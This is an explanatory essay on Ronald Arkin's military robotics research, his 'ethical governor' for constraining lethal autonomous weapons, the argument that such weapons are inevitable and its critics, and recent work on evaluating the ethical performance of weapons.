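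- A probabilistic method recognized the type of situation the robot was in and selected suitable behaviors.

The first two methods could reduce the hand-tuning of gains that HARV had needed. Unlike them, Q-learning could change which task the robot was performing as well as how it moved.

According to Energy Daily's *Designing Robots That can Reason and React* (2003), the researchers were training robots to check rooms for biohazards and, possibly, to hunt down and destroy a moving enemy tank, without anyone guiding them by joystick. The aim of destroying a tank went well beyond Demo II, whose scouts were unarmed. But Energy Daily did not report a test with a real vehicle or weapon, and it is unclear whether the tank scenario was ever tried outside simulation. The article also does not explain how a robot would have identified the tank as an enemy or whether a person would have approved the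 attack.

MARS 2020 (2002–2005) returned to robot teams, combining aerial and ground robots to give soldiers situational awareness, an up-to-date picture of their surroundings.

The Navy's HUNT project, from 2008 to 2014, used ideas from animal behavior to organize teams of different kinds of robots. Duncan, Ulam and Arkin, for example, imitated leks, the groups that males of some bird species form to attract mates. The robots gathered around a designated leader, approaching one another from a distance and backing off when they came too close. In simulation, groups of three, four and five robots settled into a triangle, a square and a pentagon. The researchers noted that relying on a leader made a group vulnerable if that robot failed or an enemy destroyed it.

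## From an unmanned combat vehicle to the expectation of autonomous weapons

While its learning project was under way, the laboratory worked on a vehicle that could carry weapons. From February 2001 to August 2002 it was a subcontractor to the defense company SAIC on the Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle program, which DARPA ran with the Army. The sponsors wanted a vehicle with no room for a crew so that it could be smaller and carry more for its size. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle (UGCV)*, the targets included 14-day missions, a range of 450 kilometers without refueling and a payload of more than 25% of the vehicle's weight.

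The SAIC team designed a six-wheeled vehicle that could withstand 7.62-millimeter bullets, fit inside a C-130 transport plane and accept several kinds of weapon. It checked the design in detailed simulations, according to *Design of an Agile Unmanned Combat Vehicle* (2003). DARPA's *Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle Phase II* (2002) reports that the program started with eight contractors, cut them to four in November 2001, and in July 2002 gave $5.5 million each to teams led by Lockheed Martin and Carnegie Mellon University to build prototypes. SAIC was not chosen to lead a team, and the laboratory's subcontract ended the following month. The two prototypes, weighing 1,500 pounds and seven tons, appeared in early 2003, according to DARPA's *Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle Prototypes Roll Out* (2003).

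The laboratory's contribution is unclear. The abstract of the SAIC team's paper does not mention Georgia Tech, and Arkin's curriculum vitae lists only the subcontract's title, dates and value. Another paper on the vehicle, published by the optics society SPIE, describes software that turned a desired path into commands for the suspension and the separately driven wheels, but the laboratory may not have developed that software.

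Arkin's *On the Ethical Quandaries of a Practicing Roboticist* (2008) gives the program as an example of his work on software for "autonomous weapons-bearing unmanned vehicle systems". The phrase is a fair description of the vehicle's purpose, but it is not evidence that anyone wrote software to select targets or fire at them, and the way DARPA divided the work makes this unlikely. According to Defense Media Network, the combat vehicle program studied a platform "with no perception", while a parallel program, PerceptOR, worked on perception using ordinary all-terrain vehicles.

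From 2001 to 2003, the laboratory also worked on communications for Future Combat Systems, the Army program that the combat vehicle tests were meant to inform.

### Arkin's turn to ethics

Arkin told Ubois in 2007 that "a perfect storm of things" had made him take more responsibility for the effects of robotics. The first was an invitation to a symposium on robot ethics at the Villa Nobel in San Remo, Italy, in January 2004. Participants included experts on the Geneva Conventions, representatives of the Vatican, and members of Pugwash, an organization that works on the dangers of weapons.

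The second was a video he saw with military colleagues. In it, an Apache helicopter, probably a mile or two away, fired at suspected insurgents who were planting roadside bombs. Arkin thought the crew had acted properly in killing the first two men, but what happened to a third seemed to him close to a violation of the Geneva Conventions' rules on wounded people. He raised it with his sponsors, who were in the room. He said no robot was involved, "but it could have" been one.

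He also created a course on robots and society, which satisfied the college's ethics requirement. His work for Sony also raised ethical concerns, and one of his daughters worried more about people growing attached to robot dogs than about his defense projects.

The Army Research Office grant began in July 2006. Arkin gave the interview about a year into the work, so his account is retrospective and may make the path look more direct than it was. His curriculum vitae supports part of the sequence, showing that he chaired a session at San Remo and in the same year became a founding co-chair of a professional committee on robot ethics.

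### What the Army grant produced

The grant's two aims were to survey opinion on robots that kill and to build an "artificial conscience" that would keep a robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a force may fire. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reported both aims as completed.

In the survey, roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and members of the public found a human soldier the most acceptable combatant, followed by a robot under a soldier's control and then an autonomous robot. The gap in acceptability was larger between the two robots than between the soldier and the controlled robot. About 56% objected to an autonomous robot taking human life, and 69% thought that robots would make wars easier to start. Most (59%) wanted an autonomous robot to be able to refuse an unethical order.

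The percentages are a poor guide to public opinion, since the typical participant was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology and robots. Only 11% of participants were women. But any bias in the sample was probably in favor of robots, which makes the majority against autonomous killing more striking.

Arkin built the conscience by extending the kind of architecture the laboratory already used. The main new component, the ethical governor, checked each lethal action that the rest of the software proposed and could veto it. A veto was needed because no military advantage was supposed to outweigh a prohibition, which could have happened if legal limits were just one more vector in the sum.

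Arkin described the logic to Ubois. The robot starts from the rule that it may never fire. It can then fire only if both of these conditions hold:

- No prohibition drawn from the laws of war or the rules of engagement applies.
- At least one obligation applies, meaning that someone has ordered the robot to fire in circumstances like these.

Suppose a drone has orders to destroy armed vehicles in a certain valley and finds one parked beside a hospital. The orders oblige it to fire, but a prohibition also applies, so the governor blocks the shot. If the same vehicle is alone on a road outside the valley, no prohibition applies, but the drone still may not fire because no order obliges it to.

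After a veto, the governor warns the operator of a possible violation and notifies the planner, which can look for another tactic or change the mission. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan) requires each constraint to have a logical form that the software can evaluate.

Arkin's design had three other parts. One built ethical limits into the robot's behaviors, so that the governor would have less to block. An "ethical adaptor" used a model of guilt to change the robot's behavior after it had done something wrong. A "responsibility advisor" told operators before a mission what they would be responsible for.

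The group tested the governor in MissionLab with a simulated fixed-wing drone. The final report lists videos of working prototypes but gives no error rates. A simulation also cannot show whether a real drone could recognize a hospital or a surrendering soldier, and the governor's decisions depend on correct recognition. In *Governing Lethal Behavior*, the 2007 technical report that set out the design, Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) reproduces the passage.

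### The argument from inevitability

Arkin had a reason for doing this work even though most of his survey participants disliked the idea of such robots. He set it out in several places, and it has four steps:

1. War will continue. In notes for the public radio program The World, written shortly before his 2009 book on the subject, he called this one of his two basic assumptions.
2. Armed forces will eventually use autonomous systems in war. This was the other assumption. He thought battle had become too fast for people to make fully informed decisions about lethal force in many cases.
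3. The robot architectures he had helped to create were "moving forward in warfare applications, with or without my participation".
4. Engineers like him should therefore make sure that the machines can obey international law.

He also made the more controversial claim that autonomous systems could eventually behave better than soldiers, because robots would not feel fear or anger and could take risks to protect civilians that no soldier would take. He cited an Army Surgeon General's report on troops in Iraq as evidence of soldiers' readiness to break the rules. That report is dated November 2006, four months after the grant began, so it strengthened his case but cannot have prompted the project.

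### How much his own projects could show

The third step is the one based on Arkin's experience, and part of it is well supported. DARPA had paid for more than a decade of work on robots that needed less steering, and it did not depend on any one group. The combat vehicle program continued without the laboratory, much as his phrase implied.

But these projects were mainly about moving, searching and coordinating. The Demo II scouts were unarmed, the SAIC vehicle design included weapons only as an option, and the tank-hunting scenario has no reported test with a real weapon. In 2004 the Navy's robotics center still described deployed ground robots as strictly teleoperated. Arkin could tell from his own work that sponsors wanted autonomous movement and that it was becoming feasible, but not that they would let a machine decide to kill. The turning points he named were a meeting, a video of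 a crewed helicopter and a course.

For the weapons themselves, he relied on other people's machines and on military plans. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of slides summarizing the technical report, shows the Predator drone, the armed TALON robot, the Fire Scout helicopter and Lockheed Martin's MULE ground vehicle. The slides also quote a military forecast that armed unmanned systems "are beginning to be fielded" and would be extremely common in the future force.

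However, an unmanned vehicle is not necessarily autonomous. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the Office of Naval Research, described the Predator as teleoperated and most, if not all, military robots of the time as "semi-autonomous at best". It also cited Congress's goals that a third of deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Remotely controlled machines would count toward both goals, so the military could meet them without letting any machine decide to fire. The Defense Department's long-term plan called armed unmanned systems highly controversial and recommended a patient, step-by-step approach.

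Lin and colleagues did find something that supports Arkin's sense of urgency. That plan, which ran to 2032, never used the word "ethics".

In later arguments, Arkin often cited weapons that already existed. *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014) reports that he told Army researchers lethal autonomy was inevitable and gave cruise missiles, Patriot missiles, Aegis cruisers and, by some definitions, land mines as examples. In *Ethics and Autonomous Systems* (2016), Arkin wrote that lethal autonomous robots had existed for decades and that the new ones were simply the next generation of precision-guided munitions.

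This makes the forecast much easier to defend but less informative. If a land mine counts, autonomous weapons had already been in use for generations when the forecast was made. The dispute is mostly about machines that pick out human targets in places where civilians may be present. A Patriot battery shooting at an incoming missile is weak evidence that armies will accept such machines.

### Objections and replies

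Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, disputed the claim of inevitability in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He argued that misleading descriptions of what robots can do were an obstacle to stopping autonomous robot warfare, and called for a prohibition on robots that select their own human targets. The philosopher Peter Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), argued that the laws of war already imply a need for human judgment, and that states therefore have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill. If Asaro is right, armies that delegate this decision will break the law, so predicting that they will do it does not justify helping them do it well.

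Arkin pointed out to Ubois that countries had already banned blinding lasers and dumdum bullets, and said he was "not averse" to a similar agreement on robots. But he did not expect one soon and would not "sit on my hands" in the meantime. This position is more modest than the word "inevitable" suggests, and easier to defend, because preparing legal limits makes sense even if the weapons are only likely.

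Arkin also took part in the politics he was predicting. He spoke at the United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, and the next year he called a ban "premature" in the title of an article. His influence on governments was probably small, but because he argued against a ban, he could not treat its absence as entirely independent of his own actions. In 2019, however, he joined Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned for a ban, and five others in proposing a path to regulation.

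Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, objected on different grounds in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and that with an autonomous weapon, neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can be. Arkin's obligations and his responsibility advisor were meant to keep a person responsible. The robot fires only because someone has obliged it to, and anyone who deploys it with the legal limits switched off commits a war crime. These measures deal with deliberate misuse better than with honest mistakes. If a commander gives a lawful order and the robot mistakes a farmer for a soldier, it is still hard to say who is to blame.

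The main practical worry is that a robot will misclassify a situation. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the ethical governor as an example and asks how anyone could ensure that this doesn't happen. Arkin largely conceded the point, saying that he chose warfare because its law is clear and that the hard part is understanding what is happening. He proposed starting with narrow tasks, such as room clearing, counter-sniper operations and guarding a perimeter, and comparing the robot with real soldiers rather than perfect ones.

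*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives Arkin some support, arguing that critics wrongly treat reliability as a simple measure. A machine might be reliable enough for an empty perimeter but far too unreliable for a market. Arkin's choice of tasks is not entirely reassuring, however. He told The World that the robots were not intended for places with many civilians, but he also proposed using them to clear buildings.

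In a letter that *The Atlantic* published in January 1947, Norbert Wiener refused to give a missile engineer a copy of his wartime research and said he would not publish work that militarists could misuse. Arkin, who chose instead to work with his sponsors, told Ubois that Wiener "probably would have strung me up".

Wiener's case shows that one famous scientist could not stop military research by refusing to take part, but it is weak evidence about whether governments could stop a particular weapon by treaty. The ban on blinding lasers suggests that they sometimes can. Unlike Wiener, who withheld his results, Arkin insisted on publishing his, which helped make "with or without my participation" true. *Military Robotics and the Robotics Community's Responsibility* (Arkin, 2011) argues that anyone in the field who creates useful robot technology is complicit, even without military funding,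 because someone will eventually put it to military use. On that view, refusing military funding, as Kuipers did, would not keep a researcher's work from being used by the military.

### The forecast in 2026

Arkin's prediction has come true in its broad form. *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons* (Sheehan, 2025) reports that both sides in Ukraine have deployed drones capable of advanced targeting and decision-making. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes broad use of "increasingly autonomous systems" in that war and calls autonomous weapons a matter of "yesterday and today". *Warfare* (September 2026) concludes that automated weapons are on the battlefield and will stay there.

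The narrower prediction is harder to judge. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* uses a wide definition, which includes ships' missile defenses and many self-guided munitions, and "increasingly autonomous" can describe a drone that steers itself to a target a person has chosen. These accounts do not show how often machines now select human targets without anyone's approval. The technology also differs from what Arkin described in 2009. He expected specialized robots to work alongside soldiers in "the so-called war after next", but much of the change has come through cheap drones.

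He was right that a ban would not come soon. *Warfare* reports that many countries support one but holdouts remain, and it favors regulating the weapons over banning them in advance. US policy allows them. The Defense Department's 2012 directive, updated in January 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack.

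### Measuring whether a weapon is ethical

Arkin, now an emeritus professor, has moved on to studying how to test such weapons. He and three colleagues, including Alan Wagner, a former doctoral student who worked on the Army grant, presented papers in May and August 2025 on evaluating the weapons' ethical performance. A third paper, in April 2026, proposed a way to quantify "ethical difficulty" so that testers can account for how hard a decision was.

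DARPA paid for at least part of this research. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the August 2025 paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, credits the agency with funding some of its examples and mentions earlier research from the Army Research Office. The paper describes a method for working out a weapon's "legal and ethical readiness", intended to reduce harm to civilians. Arkin's curriculum vitae lists no grant for any of the three papers, so it is not clear whether DARPA funded all of the work or who held the contract.

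*REBAR* (2026), a benchmark published in May, is a test of this kind. The researchers generated 215 simulated drone missions by varying conditions such as rain, fog, daylight and altitude, which gave 12 levels of ethical difficulty. The software they tested identified objects well and usually accomplished its mission. However, it scored poorly on refraining from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even at low levels of difficulty, and the researchers concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders were likely.
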